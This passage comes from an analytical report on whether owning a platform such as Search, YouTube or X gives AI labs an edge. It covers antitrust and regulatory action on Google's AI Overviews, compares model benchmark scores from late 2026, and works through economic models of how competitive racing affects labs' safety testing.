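Chegg, which sells study help, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, each also sued Google. Both argued that Google had used its power in search to obtain content for its AI without paying. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* that Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. According to Rao (2026) in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, the claims failed because they relied on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google. Another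 federal court had dismissed a similar suit earlier in the year. Montti (2026) noted in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* that Mehta did acknowledge the harm to publishers.

These dismissals make Jing's proposal, published less than three weeks later, look hard to carry out. A rival lab would have more money for lawyers than most publishers, but it would probably still have to show that Google imposed a condition on the websites it crawls. A rival such as OpenAI would also be in the awkward position of complaining that Google uses publishers' work without paying while arguing in copyright suits that it may do the same.

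### The UK's publisher measures

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for how the company behaves without proving that it broke the law. On June 3, 2026, the CMA used that power to require controls that let publishers withhold their content from Google's AI while staying in ordinary search results. The controls must cover grounding and training, including fine-tuning, both inside and outside search. Google may not lower a site's ranking for using the controls.

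The rules leave some gaps. Google doesn't have to remove text that is already in its models. It can't pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can still take the site's text from open datasets, since those are available to everyone. Within search, a publisher can't accept AI Overviews but refuse AI Mode, because the CMA thought that choices this detailed would make the controls too complicated. Google has nine months to let publishers opt out page by page.

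Google announced an opt-out the same day and said it would be available worldwide. Publishers may be reluctant to use it. Suppose ten newspapers report the same story. If one opts out, Google can write nearly the same summary from the other nine, which will share whatever clicks remain. The opt-out gives publishers bargaining power only if many of them use it together, or if a publisher has material that the others lack.

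Publishers also have little information to help them decide whether to opt out. Google's first reports on AI answers showed publishers how often their content appeared but not how often people clicked on it, according to Search Engine Journal. An executive at the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* said in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* many publishers might stay in because they feared the unknown. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if the controls don't improve publishers' position.

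The CMA expects its measures to help rival labs compete with Google on more equal terms. The measures do this by reducing Google's access to articles, not by increasing its rivals' access, since a publisher that withholds its articles from Google doesn't thereby give them to Anthropic. Independent labs benefit because Google may have to start bidding for the same licences. Google complained that parts of the rules could leave it under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. That is true in a narrow sense, but those rivals can't threaten a website with the loss of its Google traffic.

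### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a wider case in December 2025. It was concerned that Google was using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out (Fortune, 2025). The case also covers videos uploaded to YouTube. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it gives itself "privileged access" to their content that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage (SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025)).

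In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's new opt-out and why, with replies due by August 28. Their answers could determine the outcome of the publishers' part of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If most say they can't afford to opt out, the Commission will have a reason to ask for more than the CMA did, such as payment.

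AI Overviews reached France on July 22, and French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority in August (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). On October 29, five French associations of magazines, news sites and other online businesses announced a complaint to the Commission (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). They have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures. The EU investigation was still open at the end of October and could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

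The YouTube part of the case matters more to rival labs. An opt-out for creators would take videos away from Google without giving them to anyone else. The Commission could help independent labs more by requiring YouTube to let them download videos whose creators have agreed to outside training. YouTube's scraping ban still prevents those downloads.

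## Whether labs that own platforms are ahead

In November 2026 the two most capable public models came from labs that own no search engine or social network. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it. Google was close behind them on the other main index, while Meta and SpaceX trailed. This order would be very surprising if platform data decided which lab leads. The data could still give its owners a smaller advantage that other differences between the labs hide.

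### Scores in late 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale to compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, bases version 5 of its Intelligence Index on nine tests, in which office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. The table gives each lab's best score on that index in October or November.

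| Lab | Owns a large platform | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Claude Fable 5.2 | First place |
| OpenAI | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| SpaceX | Yes | Grok 4.7 | 50 at most |
| Moonshot | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Yes | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 |
| Z.ai | No | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

OpenAI's score of 62 is the sum of two figures from Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, which has 57 on the firm's page for *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's score comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta's Muse Ember is newer than Muse Wonder, but it is a cheap model that scores 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is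 the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

SpaceX's figure is an upper bound. In late October Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Grok 4.7 can't have scored more than that. Its successor, Grok 4.8, was not going to close the gap. On November 10, before its release, Musk wrote that it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). His admission is good evidence because a company's owner has every reason to claim the opposite.

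Other tests rank the models differently but support much the same conclusion. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and calls Gemini 4 Neon impressive but overrated. On tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* ranks three Claude models highest, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra and, further down, Gemini 4 Argon. Two platform-owned labs therefore placed above OpenAI on that test, and the third, Google, placed below it.

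### Google's fall and return

The order also changes quickly. Google led both indexes at different times in the year before November 2026, and in between it dropped to seventh.

| Date | Index | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Epoch | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 154 |
| February 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 |
| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tied |
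| June 2026 | Epoch | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 161 |
| September 4, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
| October 28, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 |
| November 17, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |

In the September ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), Google placed below Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Z.ai. It owned Search, YouTube and Android throughout, so ownership can't explain why it fell or recovered. The timing of releases explains much of this. Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so one new model generation raised Google's score by more than the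 gap between Meta and OpenAI in November.

Small gaps in these rankings mean little. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, while ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 when it launched, but four weeks later Artificial Analysis switched to version 5, and the two models scored 50 and 57. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, warns against comparing scores across versions.

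### Effects that an overall score could hide

Platform data is most likely to help with facts, news and video, which have little or no weight in the Artificial Analysis index. Factual accuracy counts for 10% of the score, so if a platform's data raised a model's accuracy by ten points, the overall score would rise by only one. Programming and science make up half the index, and social network data is of little help with either. Microsoft owns GitHub, the obvious source of code, but the leaders on coding agents in late October were Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

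The most striking result for a platform-owned lab is how rarely Gemini 4 guesses. AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, measures a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. Not guessing on this test counts for 5% of the index, which gives Carbon a 0.05 × (59 − 11) = 2.4 point advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra. Without it, Carbon would have been more than four points behind instead of about two.

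But a model can have a low rate without having learned more. Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 50 questions out of 100. The first guesses on two of the remaining 50 and declines the rest, so its rate is 4%. The second guesses on 30, so its rate is 60%. The models differ only in how often they guess, which developers can change in post-training by rewarding a model for declining.

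Meta's and SpaceX's models have also had low rates. Muse Ember's is 17%, mostly because it declines 64% of questions, and Grok 4.20's was also 17%, the lowest in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Platform data is unlikely to be the main cause of this apparent pattern, although Google could conceivably use Search to teach a model which of its answers lack support. Google's rate has changed much faster than its stock of data. The rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and then rose between Argon and Carbon within a month.

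Accuracy is the better measure of what a model has learned from its data, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second on it in November. Google does look strong among cheaper models, where Gemini 3.8 Flash answers 50.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 21.1% for Meta's Muse Ember. Google's access to the web could be part of the reason, but so could a larger network, since bigger models retain more facts. Meta's low score shows that owning a platform does not guarantee high accuracy.

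Neither index tests current events. GPT-6 Astra's training data ended on April 30, 2026, and OpenAI released it on September 3, so it needed search to answer questions about events that summer. Grok should do best on news that breaks on X, because live posts are hard to replace in grounding. To show this, a tester would have to ask several assistants about events of the past hour, then repeat the test with Grok's access to X switched off. Without the second test, a good result could come from a better search tool or a better model.

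If owning a platform gives a lab a lasting advantage, it is most plausibly in video generation. Google has YouTube, and ByteDance and Kuaishou, which run short-video apps, both make well-known video generators. But in December 2025 CNBC reported that a model from Runway, a start-up with no video site, had overtaken Google's in Artificial Analysis' ranking of viewers' preferences. The ranking will have changed since then, but Runway's result shows that a lab could reach the top without a platform. Even if a platform owner led by a wide margin today, the reason might be its computing power rather than its data, because generating video takes a great deal of computing power.

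### The Chinese labs

A second comparison is among Chinese labs, which all face the same government and the same American limits on buying chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba own huge platforms, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai do not. Moonshot and Z.ai were the only Chinese labs in the top seven of the September ranking. In late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any Chinese model with open or soon-to-be-open weights, and it beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and computer use. Among models whose weights anyone could already download, DeepSeek and Z.ai shared the highest score, 32.

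On the tax test, Tencent's Hy4 Preview was slightly ahead instead, passing 1.6% of attempts compared with 1.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference is too small to support any conclusion.

DeepSeek is a clearer example of an independent lab than Moonshot, which has Alibaba as an investor. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it has had funding but no source of users' data. ByteDance may care more about serving its large audience at low cost than about having the best model. In August 2025, its Doubao app overtook DeepSeek as the most used chatbot in China, with 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million, according to the analytics firm QuestMobile. The Chinese results are consistent with the view that a platform helps a company find users more than it helps its lab build a better model.

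### Distribution

Distribution is how a product reaches people, such as through a default setting on a phone or a button in an app they already use. Distribution can bring a lab revenue and interaction data, but it is a separate advantage from owning an archive of posts.

ChatGPT first became popular without the help of a parent company's platform. According to evidence in the American case against Google, Gemini had 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and ChatGPT had 600 million, by Google's estimate. Google's estimates of daily queries imply about 60 queries a month for each ChatGPT user and 12 for each Gemini user. Meta, which had put its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced a billion monthly users that May. Google estimated that Meta's assistant received just over 200 million queries a day, or about six a month for each user. Building an assistant into a popular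 platform gets many people to try it, but they may not use it much.

Google has since narrowed the gap. In February 2026 it reported more than 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app, over twice as many as in March 2025, while OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. A monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than these figures suggest. Google already owned Android and Search when Gemini was far behind, which suggests that better models and more prominent placement did more for Gemini's growth than ownership alone.

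SpaceX has had less success. It reported that only about a fifth of the monthly users of X and Grok used Grok's AI features in March 2026. Keeping rival assistants off WhatsApp, as Meta tried to do, would have protected Meta's access to users but would not have improved its model's score.

A large free audience is also expensive to serve. Huxiu reports that Google was working on a distilled version of Gemini 4 Carbon to make it affordable for services with around a billion users. At the standard price of $7.76 per task in the Artificial Analysis index, a billion people doing one such task a month would cost $7.8 billion a month. Google pays less than its list price and most questions are far easier than these tasks, but the cost of serving so many people might still lead a platform owner to focus on cheap models. That could be one reason Google spent much of 2026 on its Flash class.

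### Advertising income

Google uses its advertising profits to fund AI, a cross-subsidy on a scale that few companies can match. Its parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, about four times what SpaceX invested in its AI segment in all of 2025. This advantage comes from the profits, not from data on what people write or click, so a lab whose parent earned the same profits in another industry could buy the same chips.

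The subsidy has limits. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $9.1 billion that quarter, the second negative quarter in a row. Advertising revenue missed forecasts by about $1.4 billion, and the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Part of the investment serves Google's cloud customers rather than Gemini.

Platform profits also fund independent labs, since Google and Amazon are large shareholders in Anthropic and Microsoft is one in OpenAI. But an independent lab has to persuade investors to keep funding it, while Google can decide by itself to keep funding its lab, at least until its shareholders object. If platform-owned labs pull ahead in a downturn, the reason will more likely be their steadier income than their data.

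### Computing power and the Colossus rental

In 2026 Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the data center in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. A platform owner was thus supplying one of its lab's main rivals with computing power, which many people consider the scarcest input in AI. According to Social Media Today, Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power. That is more than SpaceX's total capital spending on AI in 2025, and it helps pay for the development of Grok.

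The foreclosure inequality explains why SpaceX would agree to this. If 30% of the customers Anthropic lost for lack of chips switched to Grok, and each brought SpaceX $100 a year in profit, refusing to rent would be more profitable only if Anthropic lost more than 500 million customers. Even if running the data center used up two-thirds of the rent, the threshold would be 167 million. Anthropic can also rent from Google and Amazon, so it would probably have lost far fewer customers than that if SpaceX had refused.

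SpaceX's decision to rent the data center to Anthropic also suggests that it either had computing power to spare or wasn't confident it could use that power to make Grok better. SpaceX accepted that Anthropic could make more money from those chips, at least for now. The rental leaves Anthropic dependent on a competitor, which may not want to renew it if Grok catches up.

SpaceX has given Anthropic some distribution as well. In October, Musk wrote that SpaceX would use whichever model handled each job best, and named Claude Opus 5.5 as one of the options. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an article from a machine-run site that checks news coverage, found a Cursor help page that describes Grok Bot as working this way, though with no start date. If SpaceX does this widely, its users will get a rival's model whenever that model is better, and the rival won't need its own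 platform to reach them.

### xAI before and after it acquired X

xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 looks like a natural experiment, because a lab without a platform acquired one. Unfortunately, the lab already had the data. Grok could use live posts from its launch in November 2023, and X's privacy policy had allowed AI training on public posts since that September. Musk controlled both companies. The purchase changed who owned the data much more than who could use it.

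Grok was competitive both before and after xAI merged with X. In February 2025, a month before the merger, Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In July, Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index. xAI attributed much of Grok 4's improvement to a large increase in reinforcement learning on its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster, which suggests that computing power improved the model more than the merger did.

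The lead did not last. Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of agents in August 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). But SpaceX ranked only fourth among labs overall in September and had fallen behind Google by late October. X had barred outside developers from training frontier models on its posts since June 2025. If those posts were a decisive input, Grok should have gained on its rivals over the next year and a half, but the best independent labs moved further ahead of it. Rivals may have kept older copies of the posts, and Grok might have done worse without exclusive access, so this is evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a smaller one.

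### What so few labs can show

Anthropic and OpenAI have become leading labs without a search engine or social network, while Meta trails despite owning several of the world's largest platforms. These cases count heavily against the strongest form of the entrenchment hypothesis, that labs without platforms cannot keep up.

They are much weaker evidence on whether platform data helps a little. Excluding Microsoft, there are five main American labs to compare, three with platforms and two without. If ownership made no difference and every order were equally likely, the two independent labs would take the top two places one time in ten. They did take the top two places in the November scores, but even this result, the most lopsided possible, could easily be luck.

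More labs would help, but not enough exist. The seven numerical scores in the table of labs have a standard deviation of about 12 points. To have a good chance of detecting an average advantage of δ points when scores have a standard deviation of σ, a researcher needs roughly 16 × (σ/δ)² labs in each group. Detecting a five-point advantage, which would be enough to change who leads, would take about 90 labs with platforms and 90 without.

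The comparison includes only the independent labs that survived. An independent lab with weak models runs out of money or loses its staff to a bigger company, as Inflection did in 2024 when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its employees. A platform company can keep a mediocre lab going for years. Comparing today's labs therefore makes independent labs look more capable, relative to platform-owned ones, than they would if the failed labs were counted.

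A platform owner could directly measure how much its data improves a model by training two versions with the same computing power, one with the platform's data and one with the best substitutes on the market, and comparing their performance. Rankings of finished products can't isolate this effect, because labs also differ in their engineers, chips and latest release dates.

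## How a data advantage changes the incentive to cut safety

Even a small advantage from platform data could change how much labs test their AI systems before release. A lead gives a lab time to test, but platform data could also help a lab that is behind threaten the leader, or make winning more valuable to every lab. Researchers have used mathematical models to study the incentive to cut safety for more than a decade. Most of these models don't include a data platform, but researchers can easily add one by changing a lab's capability, the value of winning or the harm from failure.

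### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

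A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e would mostly be the profit it loses by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, notes that a payoff of 0 for everyone means a disaster hurts all firms equally.

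Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

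s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for this case. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own level to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level and payoff of just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.24 it would get by letting the leader win.

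The formula gives the safest of several stable outcomes. If the leader expects the follower to choose a safety level of 0.1, the leader has to lower its own to 0.4 to stay ahead. The follower's choice is reckless, but the follower doesn't bear the consequences because it doesn't win.

### Who owns the data

Now suppose that one of the two labs owns a platform whose data adds 0.15 to its capability.

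| Owner of the data | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The leader | 0.45 | 0.75 | 25% |
| The follower | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |

In this model, the same data halves the risk if the leader owns it and raises the risk by half if the follower does. Risk is highest when the follower's data is worth 0.3, because the two labs are then equal and neither takes any precautions. If the data is worth more than that, the follower becomes the leader and safety rises again, returning to 0.5 when the data is worth 0.6.

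A data-sharing order, which requires a platform to give rivals access to its data, can lower safety. If the leader has to share its data with the follower, the lead shrinks from 0.45 to 0.3 and the safety level falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the follower has to share its data with the leader, the safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Both results assume the data is worth as much to the recipient as to the owner.

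With more than two labs, the incentive to cut safety depends on the gap between first and second place. When Google was briefly first in late October 2026, an order to share its data would have narrowed its lead. Three weeks later, with Anthropic and OpenAI in front, the same order would have helped them both and left the gap between them about the same. A court can't rewrite an order every time the ranking changes, so the model provides no general reason for or against sharing.

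Sharing could also come with a condition. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes reduce risk without anyone to enforce it, because both sides benefit from keeping it. A leader that is simply ordered to hand over data gets no such promise.

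### When labs can't see each other's capability

Labs don't publish how much their private data adds to their models. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With n teams, each chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, so the lead is 0.3 as before. With two teams and e = 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. If the leader secretly has data that adds 0.15 to its capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.59. If the follower secretly has the data instead, the leader still chooses 0.5 because it doesn't know that its lead has shrunk. Who owns the data therefore matters much less when the data is secret.

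But rivals know that YouTube and X exist, and they have to guess what the data is worth. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) cites earlier work in which competitors who overestimate a rival invest too much in capability, and other work in which competitors who learn they are far behind give up, which lowers the risk. Suppose the follower's data is worthless but the leader believes it adds 0.15. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.25, as it would if the data were valuable. Exaggerating the value of platform data could therefore make labs hurry even if the data has no effect on who wins.

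Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. More recent work by Fudenberg and Koh reaches a different conclusion about openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed during the race. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking a period of mutual restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the race can continue until disaster if firms take too long to find out that a rival has stopped.

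The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. They can use information about a rival only to work out how much safety they have to give up to beat it. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down, and respond if it hasn't. Labs release AI systems several times a year, so the newer models, in which firms choose repeatedly, are probably a better guide to whether openness helps.

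### The number of labs and the size of the prize

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between first and second place is the maximum divided by n + 1. It falls by half when the number of teams rises from two to five. With a maximum of 1 and e = 0.6, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
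|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 17% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 58% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 48% | 72% |

The exception is when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be capable enough to stay ahead while being careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the size of the prize and the number of labs separately. Three labs are racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to bring the danger down, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard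 by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. With Gan's values the requirement is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. If the labs chose a common pace to maximize their joint profit, they would accept a month of delay for just 0.25%.

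| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, κ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs at a common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the results are not forecasts. They are more useful for their direction. A data feedback loop makes an early start more valuable, which raises κ, and labs then race harder whether or not they own a platform.

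The same thing happens in Armstrong's model, where a larger prize raises e. Suppose a loop cuts the loser's payoff from 40% to 10% of the winner's, raising e from 0.6 to 0.9. If data had also widened the leader's lead to 0.45, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, the same as with no data and no loop. Data makes the leader safer only if it raises the lead proportionally more than it raises e.

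In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of a shared catastrophe does not stop players from racing if the advantage from being first is large enough, however severe the catastrophe would be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that if there are enough firms, they race even when the winner loses on average. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

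The prize may be smaller than it is in these models. According to an article in Lawfare, AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant, and competitors quickly copy and distil what the leader has learned. If so, e is lower, which makes the leader safer, but copying also shrinks the lead. If the lead and e both fall by half, the safety level stays the same.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow down to the common pace because none could get ahead. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, labs with equal capabilities take no precautions at all, because a lab can still win by being less careful. A data-sharing order gives labs one more input in common but leaves their research private, so its effect is likely to be closer to the one in Armstrong's model.

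Closing a platform's data could also keep some labs out of the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows, so fewer entrants would mean less risk. But the small firms that suffered most from Meta's WhatsApp ban weren't racing to the frontier, and labs such as DeepSeek have come fairly close to it without a platform. Closed data could also keep out a safer competitor. UChicago News reports that a government-backed project designed for safety could encourage private labs to be more careful. Such a project would need data too.

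### Followers that gamble

In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a lab in third place can also release a dangerous AI system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows for this in a race between two states, where the follower can deploy an inferior version of a technology before it understands the risks.

A simplified version of the follower's choice explains their main result. Winning is worth 0, losing costs e and a disaster costs 1. If the follower waits, the leader wins safely. If it gambles, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability δ, and otherwise the leader wins. Gambling pays if

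e(w + δ) > δ

When the risk of disaster is 11% and enmity (e) is 0.6, the follower gambles if its chance of winning is above about 7%. If enmity is 0.3, that threshold rises to about 26%. The most dangerous follower is well behind but still able to win, because a follower with no real hope gives up and one that has caught up can often get the same performance more safely.

This can reverse the results for platform data. Data that widens the lead might push a patient follower to gamble on safety, or leave it so far behind that it stops trying. Data that helps the follower catch up might make it less inclined to gamble. Stafford and colleagues wrote about states, but their assumption that a follower can do harm fits AI labs better than Armstrong's. As a corporate example, they write that Meta knowingly used algorithms that promoted posts likely to make people angry, to protect a declining market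 share.

The leader may respond to a rival that gambles by taking more risk to finish first. But Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium in which the leader is patient. The follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or the follower catches up. A larger lead allows a longer pause, as the more optimistic version of the sceptical hypothesis predicts.

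Firms will want to pause only if the danger is large enough. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% a year without any risk if they keep pace with safety research. The slower pace is better for them only if racing adds a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10% a year. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low enough, even if one firm has a wide lead.

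*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, using 338 participants in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. Whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% made no difference to how safely people played, though the researchers had expected safer play at 90%.

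They then looked for other patterns and found that, after a round in which both players had moved safely, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 0.74. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves, and the estimates imply that it disappears or even reverses for players who have just moved unsafely. The evidence that players copied risk-taking was clearer. An opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8. If labs behave similarly, a rival that rushes could lower safety more than a rival that owns useful data. However, the participants were not companies, and an unsafe move could hurt only the player who made it.

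### Releasing early to gather data

A lab that depends on its own users for data can't collect any until it releases a model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give this as one reason for a first-mover advantage. In their analysis, two firms each choose between releasing a model now and spending one period testing it. The model is unsafe with probability λ, and an unsafe release costs L times the profit a safe one would earn in a period. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps a share k of the market after its rival arrives.

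For example, suppose that λ is 55% and L is 1, that both firms' models have the same flaws, and that later profits count as much as present ones. Suppose also that testing detects every unsafe model. Releasing without a test then loses 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in the first period, on average, if the firm has the market to itself. The result depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps:

| Share the first firm keeps | What the firms do |
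|---|---|
| 60% | Both test |
| 70% | Both test, or both release early because each expects the other to |
| 80% | Both release early |

Each firm earns 0.225 on average if both test and 0.175 if both release early. At 80%, competition leads both firms to skip a test that would have caught every unsafe model, and both earn less as a result. A stronger data feedback loop, or anything else that raises k, makes this outcome more likely.

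A platform-owned lab may already have its parent's interaction data, so an independent lab has more to learn from an early release. This difference was probably larger before ChatGPT, and it is smaller for a lab that already has hundreds of millions of users.

A platform's existing users have a less clear effect, because they give its lab less to lose by coming second but more to gain by coming first. Suppose a platform-owned lab gets 80% of the market if it releases first and 40% if it releases second, while an independent lab gets 60% if first and 20% if second. With the other numbers unchanged, the platform-owned lab does slightly better by testing if its rival releases early, earning 0.18 instead of 0.175. But if the rival tests, it does better by releasing early, earning 0.26 instead of 0.225.

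Firms can also wait longer than is commercially sensible. When tests are unreliable and two models probably have the same flaws, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal the dangers. A platform owner is well placed to wait, since it can reach its users quickly once it decides to release. Waiting would make its own releases safer, but it would leave the public to find the flaws in the other firm's model.

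### What a large parent can lose

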